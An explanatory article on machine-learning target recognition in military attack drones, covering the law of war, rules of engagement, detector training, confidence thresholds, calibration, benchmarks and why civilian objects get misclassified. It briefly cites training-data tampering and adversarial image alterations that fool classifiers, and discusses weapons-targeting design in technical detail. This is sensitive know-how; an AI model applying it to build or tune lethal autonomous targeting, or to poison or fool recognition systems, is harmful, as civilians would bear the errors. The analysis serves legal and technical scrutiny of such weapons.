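# Machine learning in military drones: target misclassification, rules of engagement and adaptive targeting

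## What do rules of engagement ask of a drone that picks its own target?

A military drone is an uncrewed aircraft that an armed force uses to watch, carry loads or attack. Many of the cheap attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine fly into their targets and explode. Some now carry a camera and a small onboard computer with image-recognition software. Engineers build this software by machine learning, showing a program many labelled pictures and adjusting it until it sorts new pictures into classes such as "tank" or "truck".

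Jamming is a major reason for putting target-recognition software on drones. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone that can recognise its target can finish the attack after losing its radio link. But soldiers may not attack everything they recognise. They must follow the law of war and their military's rules of engagement, which are orders on when, against whom and how its forces may use force. Both sets of rules are written for people, and how they apply to a drone depends on how much of the choice of target a person has left to software.

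### Who picks the target

In remote piloting, a person flies the drone over a radio link or a cable and decides what to hit. Outlook India (2026) counts a drone as remotely piloted even if software helps it navigate or identify objects, because the person keeps control.

Other software proposes targets to a person and applies no force itself. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the American Project Maven, which detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images and passes its annotations to human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks intelligence sources, for instance whether a flagged telephone is at a particular address, before it alerts an analyst. Israel's military maintains that analysts identify the targets and officers approve them. With such software, a person makes at least one decision before any weapon is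 used, though Sari warns that this decision can shrink to confirming the machine's proposal.

In last-mile autonomy, a person picks the target and software steers the drone to it in the final seconds, holding the lock even if jamming cuts the link. Both sides in Ukraine use it routinely. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* describes a public test held in September 2026 with Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and their products were recommended for procurement. The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance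 had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to strike.

That pass mark counts hits. In its description, the ministry mentions no civilian vehicles on the range and no credit for leaving one alone. The test is reasonable enough if a pilot has already chosen the vehicle, but it would be a poor test of a drone that had to choose its own target.

Once launched, a self-targeting drone selects and attacks a specific target with no further human decision. Its operators give it an area and a class of object, and its software finds something in the area that fits. A Russian drone reportedly did this in a July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia that killed three people. According to Hindustan Times, the same airframe, camera and computer can be used for last-mile autonomy or self-targeting, and the difference lies in the software and in whether a person made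 the final choice.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Two definitions of an autonomous weapon dominate the debate. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines it as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon strikes if what its sensors detect, such as heat, movement or shape, fits a target profile, the set of sensor features or object classes that it treats as a target. The ICRC writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that "it is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

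The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and could override it. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.)

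Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the weapon is. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this shared position the "standard view" and object that it is too broad, since it includes landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radar signals, some of them decades old. Their objection is reasonable, but the breadth matters little here. Both definitions identify the point at which a person stops choosing the specific target.

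The ICRC and the U.S. Department of Defense also both exclude last-mile autonomy from their definitions of autonomous weapons. For the ICRC, locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, as long as an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". Its directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a particular model of tank. So a drone that an operator sends against one column of tanks on one road is semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to find and hit any tank of a given model is autonomous.

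The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that a conference in November gave negotiators two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate for a binding treaty. The agreed definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, largely follows the American one and adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They doubt that this addition narrows the definition much, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

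These definitions all use the word "select", but Sari finds that selecting a target usually has two parts. A person selects a category, such as enemy armoured vehicles, and the weapon then finds an instance of it. Even a self-targeting drone therefore chooses its targets from a category its operators have approved, but they have not approved the particular target it strikes.

### What the law of war requires

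Three principles of the law of war govern attacks with any weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends autonomous weapons, sets out the treaty wording, most of it from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds.

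Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack can therefore be lawful even if the attacker foresees civilian deaths.

The duty of precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible.

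Lawyers disagree about when the duty to verify a target must be met if the drone selects the target itself. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, the commander must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict constraints on the weapon and where it operates. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual person or object attacked. Nobody knows at launch who or what that will be, so the operator cannot fully meet the duty until the drone has found a target.

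The ICRC's reading would require a commander who cannot foresee every possible strike to narrow the mission until they can. Under Sari's, even a narrow mission would leave some checks to be made during flight, when only the software can make them. Sari's reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because checking a category of target cannot reveal that one target in it is full of schoolchildren. But it is harder to accept for anyone who wants people to make all the legal judgements.

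### What rules of engagement add

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of war. A commander may forbid attacks that the law would allow, such as those on any vehicle within some distance of a border or a hospital, for diplomatic reasons or out of caution. The American directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement. Before such a weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that operators can use it under applicable or reasonably expected rules, so its designers have to allow for rules that nobody has written yet.

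In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, staff first develop a file on a possible target that covers what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. A validation review then considers whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. Validated targets go on a list, which may be a restricted list or a no-strike list, and those that receive final approval go to the units that will attack them. Targets identified too late for this process go through a shorter, less formal version with the same kinds of criteria.

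Rules of engagement require positive identification before an attack, meaning a specified level of certainty that the object is a lawful target. Under the NATO procedure, the crew must determine, by sight, electronic sensors or other means, that the object in front of them is the target the staff validated. They compare the object with a file on that target. A drone that picks its own target has no such file, because nobody singled out the object before launch, so it compares the object with a target profile instead. A match establishes that the object looks like a member of the approved class. Whether that particular object is a lawful target at the time of the attack must be determined by some other means, or it is not checked at all.

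Many engagements do not start from a target list. The US Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 and whose main part is unclassified, allow force based on either status or conduct. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack its members because of their status, without waiting for them to do anything. The conduct that justifies force is a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other people and property that the rules designate, including force that directly impedes the mission of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and whoever decides must weigh all the facts and circumstances known at the time.

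Hostile intent is harder to identify than a hostile act. A sensor may register the muzzle flash when somebody fires, but judging intent means predicting what somebody is going to do. A man carrying a rifle towards a checkpoint may be an attacker, a guard coming on shift or a hunter. Soldiers decide between these partly by, for example, shouting a warning and watching how he responds.

Permissions also change during an operation. Under the American rules, commanders can request supplemental measures, and higher authorities can grant or restrict them. A ceasefire may begin, or a friendly unit may move nearby. A pilot hears of such changes over the radio, but the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia had no radio link to their operators, so no new order could have reached them. The U.S. Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match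 the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get more input from the operator. A drone without a link can only break off, and it has to recognise on its own when to do so.

### Status, conduct and intent through a camera

The rules refer to status, conduct and intent, while the sensors on the ICRC's list measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed and sound. These measurements can be good evidence of status or conduct, but how good depends heavily on the object.

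*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics exaggerate the gap. In a war between regular armies, much of distinction is a matter of recognising objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so a weapon that reliably recognises tanks meets most of the principle's requirements, though the attacker must still consider the civilians nearby. A soldier who wants to surrender has to express it clearly, by raising his hands or showing a white flag, so the law does not require an attacker to guess his intentions. The article holds that machines can recognise such patterns and that some existing platforms already do.

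The argument about tanks seems right. The argument about surrender is weaker for an aerial drone, which may see a man for only a few seconds, although the legal test, according to the article, is what information was reasonably available to the attacker. Neither argument extends to hostile intent, because someone about to attack usually tries to hide it, unlike someone who is surrendering.

Objects that are military only because of their use are harder still. The ICRC says that their status depends on nuanced cues that are poorly suited to a generalised target profile. The article's example of a likely error is civilian construction machinery in an area where anti-tank weapons are searching for targets. Suppose army engineers use an excavator to dig trenches for their infantry. It is then a military objective, and attacking it can be lawful. The next day the same machine is digging up a broken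 water main for a nearby town, which makes it a civilian object that may not be targeted. Its shape, engine heat and arm movement are the same on both days, and the target profile has no feature that records whom the work is for.

A human observer might work out what the excavator is being used for from the soldiers standing around the trench, or from having watched the site since morning. Mission planners could settle part of the question before launch by keeping the drone out of the town. Rules of engagement could use either approach. The drone can follow an order not to attack construction machinery inside the town, as long as it can determine its own position and the order does not change. But an order that permits an attack only after someone has seen the machine working on a military position requires a judgement about use, which software trained only to recognise excavators cannot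 make. The law of war has a rule for cases of doubt, but the software may register no doubt here, because the object really is an excavator and the match is equally good on both days.

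## How does the software decide that an object is a target?

Little is public about the software inside the drones flying in Ukraine, but published computer vision research explains how such programs work. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers typically train them on thousands of images in broad categories such as "military truck", "person" or fuel storage tanks. Investigators think the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia most likely picked out propane tanks. The steps below come from published detectors, and a given weapon may combine them differently.

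### From labelled pictures to a chosen target

People first draw boxes around the objects in a set of pictures and give each box a class. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 drone images with more than 4,100 labels in seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. Public collections of military images are scarce and often small. *AutoDetect* (2025), a project on attacks that tamper with training data, assembled 1,456 pictures from online sources in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Civilian collections are larger. VisDrone, which is often used to train and test detectors on aerial images, has 10,209 drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. Its ten classes include pedestrians, cars and trucks, but nothing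 military.

A neural network is in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, it produces boxes and classes for each picture, and a second formula, the loss, measures how far these are from the human labels. The training program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Shuvo and colleagues used a loss with three parts, which measure errors in whether a box holds an object, which class the object belongs to, and how well the box fits. They ran 100 rounds and kept the version that did best on a separate set of validation pictures.

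For each new video frame, the trained network proposes many boxes that might contain an object and gives each a raw score for every class. In one method, described in *LiG-DETR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the software ranks the boxes by each one's highest class score and passes the top ones to a second stage that makes the final predictions. A standard function converts a raw score into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

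The decision depends heavily on how many pixels the object covers. To save computing time, neural networks work on coarser and coarser versions of the frame, and many discard the finest version. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* that an object only four pixels wide can then shrink to almost a single point.

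A standard classifier can only rank the classes its makers gave it. One common formula turns the raw scores $z$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A classifier with only the three *AutoDetect* classes might give a combine harvester raw scores of 2 for tank and 0 for both car and truck. The formula turns these into 79% for "tank". Much lower raw scores of −8, −10 and −10 would also give 79%, because only the differences between the scores count. The 79% means that the harvester resembles a tank more than it resembles a car or a truck.

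Detectors can usually treat a box as background and report nothing, but they cannot report a class that isn't on their list. "Soldier" is the only human class among the seven in Shuvo and colleagues' data, so a detector with those classes can report a farmer as a soldier or leave him out, but cannot report him as a civilian.

The software next discards every box whose confidence score is below the threshold. Evaluations commonly set the threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5, according to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). Those values are research conventions, and there is no reason to expect them to suit a weapon.

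*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that an object the detector misses has no confidence score. Detectors also don't give a probability that a region is empty, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025). If a frame has a box around a military truck and no box marked "person" beside it, the software has not estimated how likely it is that nobody is standing there. Anyone who needs that estimate, for instance to judge the expected harm to civilians, has to get it some other way.

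A tracking program then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the drone follows one truck instead of finding a new truck in every frame. One popular tracker, ByteTrack, links nearly every box, including those with low scores, according to *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026). This helps the software keep track of a vehicle that passes behind a tree. It could also preserve a low-scoring false detection until it scores higher in a later frame.

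If several tracks remain, the drone needs a rule for choosing between them. It might choose the track with the highest score, the nearest one, or one in the class that its operators ranked first. Choosing the highest score is dangerous without a strict threshold, because some object always scores highest, even in an area with no targets.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of a target where there is none, and a false negative is a real target that the software misses. Researchers combine the counts into two measures:

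$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the software reports. Shuvo and colleagues measured a precision of 0.752 and a recall of 0.623 on simulated thermal images, so about a quarter of the detector's reports were wrong and it missed more than a third of the labelled objects. The images were recoloured ordinary photographs, so results with a real thermal camera could differ. A higher threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the software reports fewer objects.

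The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the software reports as targets. When targets are rare, most reports can be wrong even if this rate is only 5%. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are targets. If the software detects 90% of the targets, it makes 9 correct reports. It also reports 5% of the other 990 vehicles, which adds about 50 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of reports that are correct, is therefore about 15% (9 out of 59).

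In general, if $\pi$ is the share of objects that are targets, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to the same 1,000 vehicles, with 90% of the targets detected each time.

| False-alarm rate | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

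Precision depends far more on the share of vehicles that are targets than on how many of those targets the software finds. If the software caught all 10 targets and still had a 5% false-alarm rate, precision would rise only to 17%. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, as might happen over an armoured column, the original software would make 450 correct reports and 25 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%. Over an ordinary road, more than 8 in 10 of its reports could be wrong, even with the same software and weather. A trial that counts hits on one known vehicle, like Ukraine's in September 2026, measures how often the software misses a target but not its false-alarm rate.

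### Many looks at the same road

So far each vehicle has had one look, but a camera takes many frames a second. If each look has a false-alarm chance $f$ and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ looks is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Software that rarely mistakes an object for a target in a single image can still be likely to do so at least once during a flight, because it checks many images. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% per image and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% after 100 images and about 63% after 1,000. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 1,000 images in about 33 seconds.

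However, detections close together in time are highly correlated, although standard tracking models assume they are independent, according to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019). *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains that this is because the images all come from the same surroundings. If a shadow makes a tractor look like a gun carriage in one frame, the shadow is still there in the next.

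Suppose the 1,000 looks consist of 50 frames of each of 20 vehicles. If every frame were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. At the other extreme, if the software gave each vehicle the same label in all 50 frames, the chance would be 2%. Both cases average one false frame, but in the second the errors come in runs of 50.

Whether errors are independent from frame to frame affects a common safeguard, acting only after several detections in a row. If they were independent, requiring five in a row would reduce a 0.1% chance of error to one in a quadrillion. If each error lasted for 50 frames, the requirement would make no difference. Real drones fall between these extremes. Developers who assume independence will overestimate how often a drone raises a false alarm and, more dangerously, how much protection they get by waiting for confirmation.

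### Where to set the threshold

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a lawful target, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a wrong attack and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a real target. An attack has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, since it is wrong with probability $1-p$. Holding fire has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Attacking is the cheaper choice if

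$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

and rearranging this gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) sets out the same derivation and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a wrong attack and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.999.

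The costs can differ between objects. Wrongly attacking a full bus is worse than wrongly attacking an empty van, so the bus calls for a higher threshold. The simple rule also leaves out bystanders who die when the drone hits a real target. If $C_B$ is the cost of that harm, the condition becomes $p > C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN}-C_B)$. Once $C_B$ is as large as $C_{FN}$, the drone should hold fire even if the object is certain to be a target. This resembles the principle of proportionality, although the law does not define that principle as a sum of costs.

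The rule needs a true probability, and *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that scores which only rank objects correctly are not enough. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so that eight in ten detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, measured calibration for detectors of people in infrared drone images. The detectors did well on the standard accuracy measure, but before correction their scores were off by an average of six to seven percentage points, under a measure that also accounts for the position of the bounding box.

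They also found that a common correction made matters worse. It trains the detector to lower its score whenever a box overlaps too little with the true one. But when a person is only 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of just 0.30, even though it is plainly on the person. The correction therefore trained the detector to give good detections low scores. Zhang and Su reduced the problem by measuring the distance between the boxes instead of their overlap.

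If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a miss, the drone has to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.93, and an average error of six or seven percentage points is enough to erase that difference.

Calibration also depends on the mix of objects. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on images in which half of the vehicles are targets, and it gives a vehicle a score of 0.9. That score means odds of 9 to 1, and because the mix was even, those odds come entirely from the vehicle's appearance. Now the drone flies over the road where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are targets, so the odds that any one vehicle is a target start at 1 to 99. For a vehicle with the same appearance, the odds are 9 times higher, or 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%, but the detector still gives it a score of 0.9. Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix on the mission, but in a war they may have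 to guess it.

There may also be no usable threshold. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), researchers applied the rule to a program that flags malicious edits. When they treated a false positive as more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold in practice rose to 1, and the program could no longer separate good edits from bad. If a weapon's software behaved this way at the weight its commander gives to a wrong attack, then under the rule the commander should not use it.

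Finally, somebody has to choose a value for $C_{FP}$, which includes the deaths of civilians. Many people reject this step because a dead family and a supply truck that got away can't be measured in a common unit, and because a number in the software applies to every attack without anybody thinking again about the people in front of the camera. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper critical of such weapons, Colijn and Podar (2025) object that these systems work only by turning potential targets into objects and categories, and that human values are very hard to write into a program. The ICRC similarly holds that people cannot delegate the legal judgement.

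The reply is that every threshold already implies a ratio. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold $t$ implies that a wrong attack is $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.5 implies that killing a civilian by mistake is no worse than letting a truck escape, whether or not anybody wrote that down. With 0.8, the ratio is four to one. If the scores are not calibrated, nobody knows the ratio. This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to make commanders state the number. But it assumes that software will make the decision, and many of the people who object to the formula also object to that.

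### What benchmarks on drone images measure

Researchers usually report average precision (AP). They rank all of a detector's detections by confidence, work down the list, and calculate precision and recall at each step. AP is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and researchers often average it again over the classes. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps enough with the true one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The lenient version, AP50, requires an overlap of at least 50%, while the strict version averages the results for ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

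Wang and colleagues' detector reached a strict AP of 40.6% on VisDrone, the highest of those they compared, but only 33.1% on small objects. Zhang, Gao and colleagues' detector reached 37.1%. Its AP differed widely between classes, at 64.4% for cars, 40.0% for trucks and 34.9% for pedestrians. When trained only on cloudy scenes, it reached 34.8% on other cloudy scenes and 22.0% at night. *MQCODet* (2026) reports results for pedestrians in paired colour and thermal images.

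Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test for weapons in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. Their group, which included researchers from the arms manufacturers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, tested eight families of freely available detectors on footage of tanks, other vehicles and people from military sites in France and Norway. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The highest AP50 on aerial images was 27.1%, from a detector with extra training on VisDrone. Without that training, the same detector scored 17.5%. No detector exceeded a strict AP of 10% on small objects in aerial images.

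| Source | Images | AP50 | Strict AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | VisDrone, ten civilian classes | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | VisDrone, ten civilian classes | not given | 37.1% |
| *MQCODet* | VTUAV-det, pedestrians in colour and thermal | 79.4% | 37.1% |
| Shuvo and colleagues | Military drone images in four altered versions | 60.3–70.1% | 37.4–48.4% |
| Liezenga and colleagues | Military footage from the air | 27.1% at best | 10% or less on small objects |

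Liezenga and colleagues reported low figures for detectors that had never trained on the military footage. The aerial part of their test was also small, with 654 frames from one site. They conclude that training on military images is still crucial. An army with a large collection of its own images could do much better, but public benchmarks cannot be used to measure how much better.

Some of the errors that lower a detector's AP would not matter in an attack, so an AP of 40% does not mean that 60% of attacks would be wrong. Liezenga and colleagues found that a detector sometimes lost credit for a tank it had found because its box left out the gun barrel. In Zhang and Su's infrared images, when no other person was nearby, 83.8% of the detections that failed the 50% overlap test passed a test based on distance.

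AP also hides important errors in other ways. It summarises a detector's performance across many thresholds, while a drone uses one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses work by Oksuz and colleagues, who argue that a deployed detector needs testing at the threshold it will use. Even then, a threshold chosen on familiar images does not guarantee any particular miss rate in different conditions. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024), AP penalises wrong reports only mildly when their confidence is low, so a detector can produce many of them and still rank well. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) objects that AP scores each image separately. AP therefore does not distinguish a false alarm that lasts one frame from one that lasts long enough for a drone to attack.

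Calculating a wrongful-attack rate would require knowing how many non-targets the drone passes on a typical flight, how many of them the software tracks as targets at the threshold it actually uses, and how often the drone then chooses one of those. None of the benchmarks above provides these numbers.

They also use the wrong classes. On VisDrone, a detector is correct if it labels a truck "truck", regardless of who owns the truck or what it carries. Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class so that they could test detectors trained on civilian pictures. A detector could therefore score 100% on their test without being able to tell a tank from a bus, and they accept that a person would have to judge whether a vehicle was a threat.

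## Why are everyday objects mistaken for threats?

A drone that picks its own targets can wrongly attack an everyday object because of a misreading, a missing class or a misjudged use.

A misreading occurs when the software has a class for an object but assigns it to a different one. Shuvo and colleagues used seven classes, including "vehicle" and "multiple rocket launcher". A detector with those classes misreads a truck loaded with pipes if it labels the truck a rocket launcher.

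When the software has no class for an object, it gives the object the label of something similar. The combine harvester, for example, scored 79% as a tank when the other classes were car and truck. If the developers had included a class for farm machinery, the same error would be a misreading, because the correct label would have been available.

When an object's use is misjudged, the label is correct but doesn't justify an attack. For example, the software may correctly identify a pickup that is carrying vegetables. The same can happen with a phone, a shovel or a fuel tank.

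### Why software misreads objects

At long range, an object covers too few pixels to show the details that would identify it. If a camera has $N$ pixels across and a field of view of $\theta$, then at distance $d$ the width that each pixel covers is

$$s = \frac{2d\tan(\theta/2)}{N}$$

For a camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 60-degree view, each pixel covers 30 centimetres at 500 metres and 6 centimetres at 100 metres. At 500 metres, a truck 8 metres long spans about 27 pixels, but each 15-centimetre pipe it carries is only half a pixel wide, so the load looks like a grey block that could just as well be launch tubes. Many detectors also shrink the frame first. Liezenga and colleagues ran theirs at 640 by 640 pixels, which would reduce the truck to 9 pixels. At 100 metres and full resolution, each pipe is two or three pixels wide and may start to look different from a launch tube, but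 a drone flying at 30 metres a second is then about three seconds from impact.

The view from above removes other clues. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) points out that detectors trained on ground-level photographs rely on features such as a car's wheels, which a camera pointing straight down can't see. From that angle, many trucks and launchers look like long rectangles.

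Thermal cameras work at night because they record heat instead of reflected light. But they don't capture colour and often miss painted markings, so a red cross may not show if the paint is as warm as the roof around it. Different objects can also look alike in thermal images. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the hypothetical example of an infrared sensor mistaking several radiators close together for people. Fog causes similar errors in daylight. According to *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), dense fog and high altitude blur an object's features, so detectors more easily confuse background structures with targets.

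Software can also rely on the background instead of the object. Training changes a network's numbers in whatever way reduces the loss, whether the useful pattern is on the tank or beside it. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand in churned mud, mud will raise the score for "tank", including for a tractor in a ploughed field. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, call such patterns visual shortcuts. Ordinary testing can miss them because, as Colijn and Podar describe, developers commonly split one set of data at random into training and test parts. The mud is then in both parts, so a network that relies on it can still score well on the test.

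Gaps and errors in the training data make the problem worse. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that image datasets for detecting drones in flight often include too little bad weather and too few seasons. Labels can also be poor. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services to label its drone footage. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers were so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images.

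### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the software has to work. Snow hides the ground and the tops of vehicles, dust hides wheels and tracks, and a steeper camera angle shows a vehicle's roof instead of its side. A tank's pixels then no longer match the patterns that the network associates with tanks.

The best-known military example is a US Air Force test that became public in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program did well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. When it searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost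 directly above, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its answers, most of which were wrong, and not a measure of its accuracy. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so readers can't calculate how far its accuracy fell. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and any of them could have contributed to the drop.

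The false confidence is the more serious problem for a weapon. Suppose the 25% was the share of the program's detections that were correct. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.9 means to treat a wrong attack as 9 times as bad as a miss. But if the true probability is 0.25, attacking makes sense only if a wrong attack is at most a third as bad as a miss. That is one twenty-seventh of the ratio the commander intended, and the commander could not tell this from the scores.

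Later figures come mostly from Maven, which proposes targets to people. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, its accuracy was roughly 60% overall and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy also fell to 30% or lower when the military took algorithms that worked well enough in the desert and used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, Manson said, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks, or to distinguish those with their turrets blown off, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%.

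These figures are good evidence that recognition gets much worse in unfamiliar conditions, but weak evidence of how often a drone would attack civilians, because none of them separates missed targets from objects wrongly identified as targets. Missing a target is a military failure, but it does not by itself endanger civilians. For example, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told reporters that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

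Conditions also change during a war. Colijn and Podar give the example of new uniforms, which make combatants harder to recognise even for software that worked well when the fighting began. They add that legal definitions can change, so the correct classification of the same image can change too.

### Objects that belong to no class

Popular Science describes a demonstration in October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company showed an algorithm that he said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. This may have happened because the software's classes included only vehicles, which would have left it with no correct label for a tree or a person.

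Broader classes cover more objects but identify each one less precisely. The merged "vehicle" class in Liezenga and colleagues' test included ambulances, fire engines and hot-air balloons, so a weapon could not use it as a target profile.

Another remedy is an open-vocabulary detector, which compares parts of a picture with words, so a user can type in a class it was not specifically trained to detect. Tsourveloudis tested five of these detectors, none specially trained on aerial images, on 3,592 aerial images containing 86,558 objects in 80 categories. The best one found 24.7% of the objects, but 69% of its detections were wrong, and it processed only 8.5 frames a second. The two fastest processed more than 50 frames a second, but each found at most 2% of the objects.

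Tsourveloudis then gave one detector only the names of the categories in each picture, an average of 3.2 instead of 80. Its correct detections rose from 218 to as many as 3,409. He concludes that confusion between categories was the main problem. This is only partly convincing, because the detector still missed about 96% of the objects with the short lists. Nobody could give a drone such a list, since that would require knowing in advance what was in front of its camera.

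### Errors that no person would make

Image classifiers label objects by calculating scores from patterns of pixels, without understanding what the objects are. A change that people barely notice can therefore alter enough of those patterns to produce a different label. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers slightly altered pictures of school buses and turtles. Classifiers then labelled the buses as ostriches and the turtles as rifles, though a person would still have seen a bus and a turtle.

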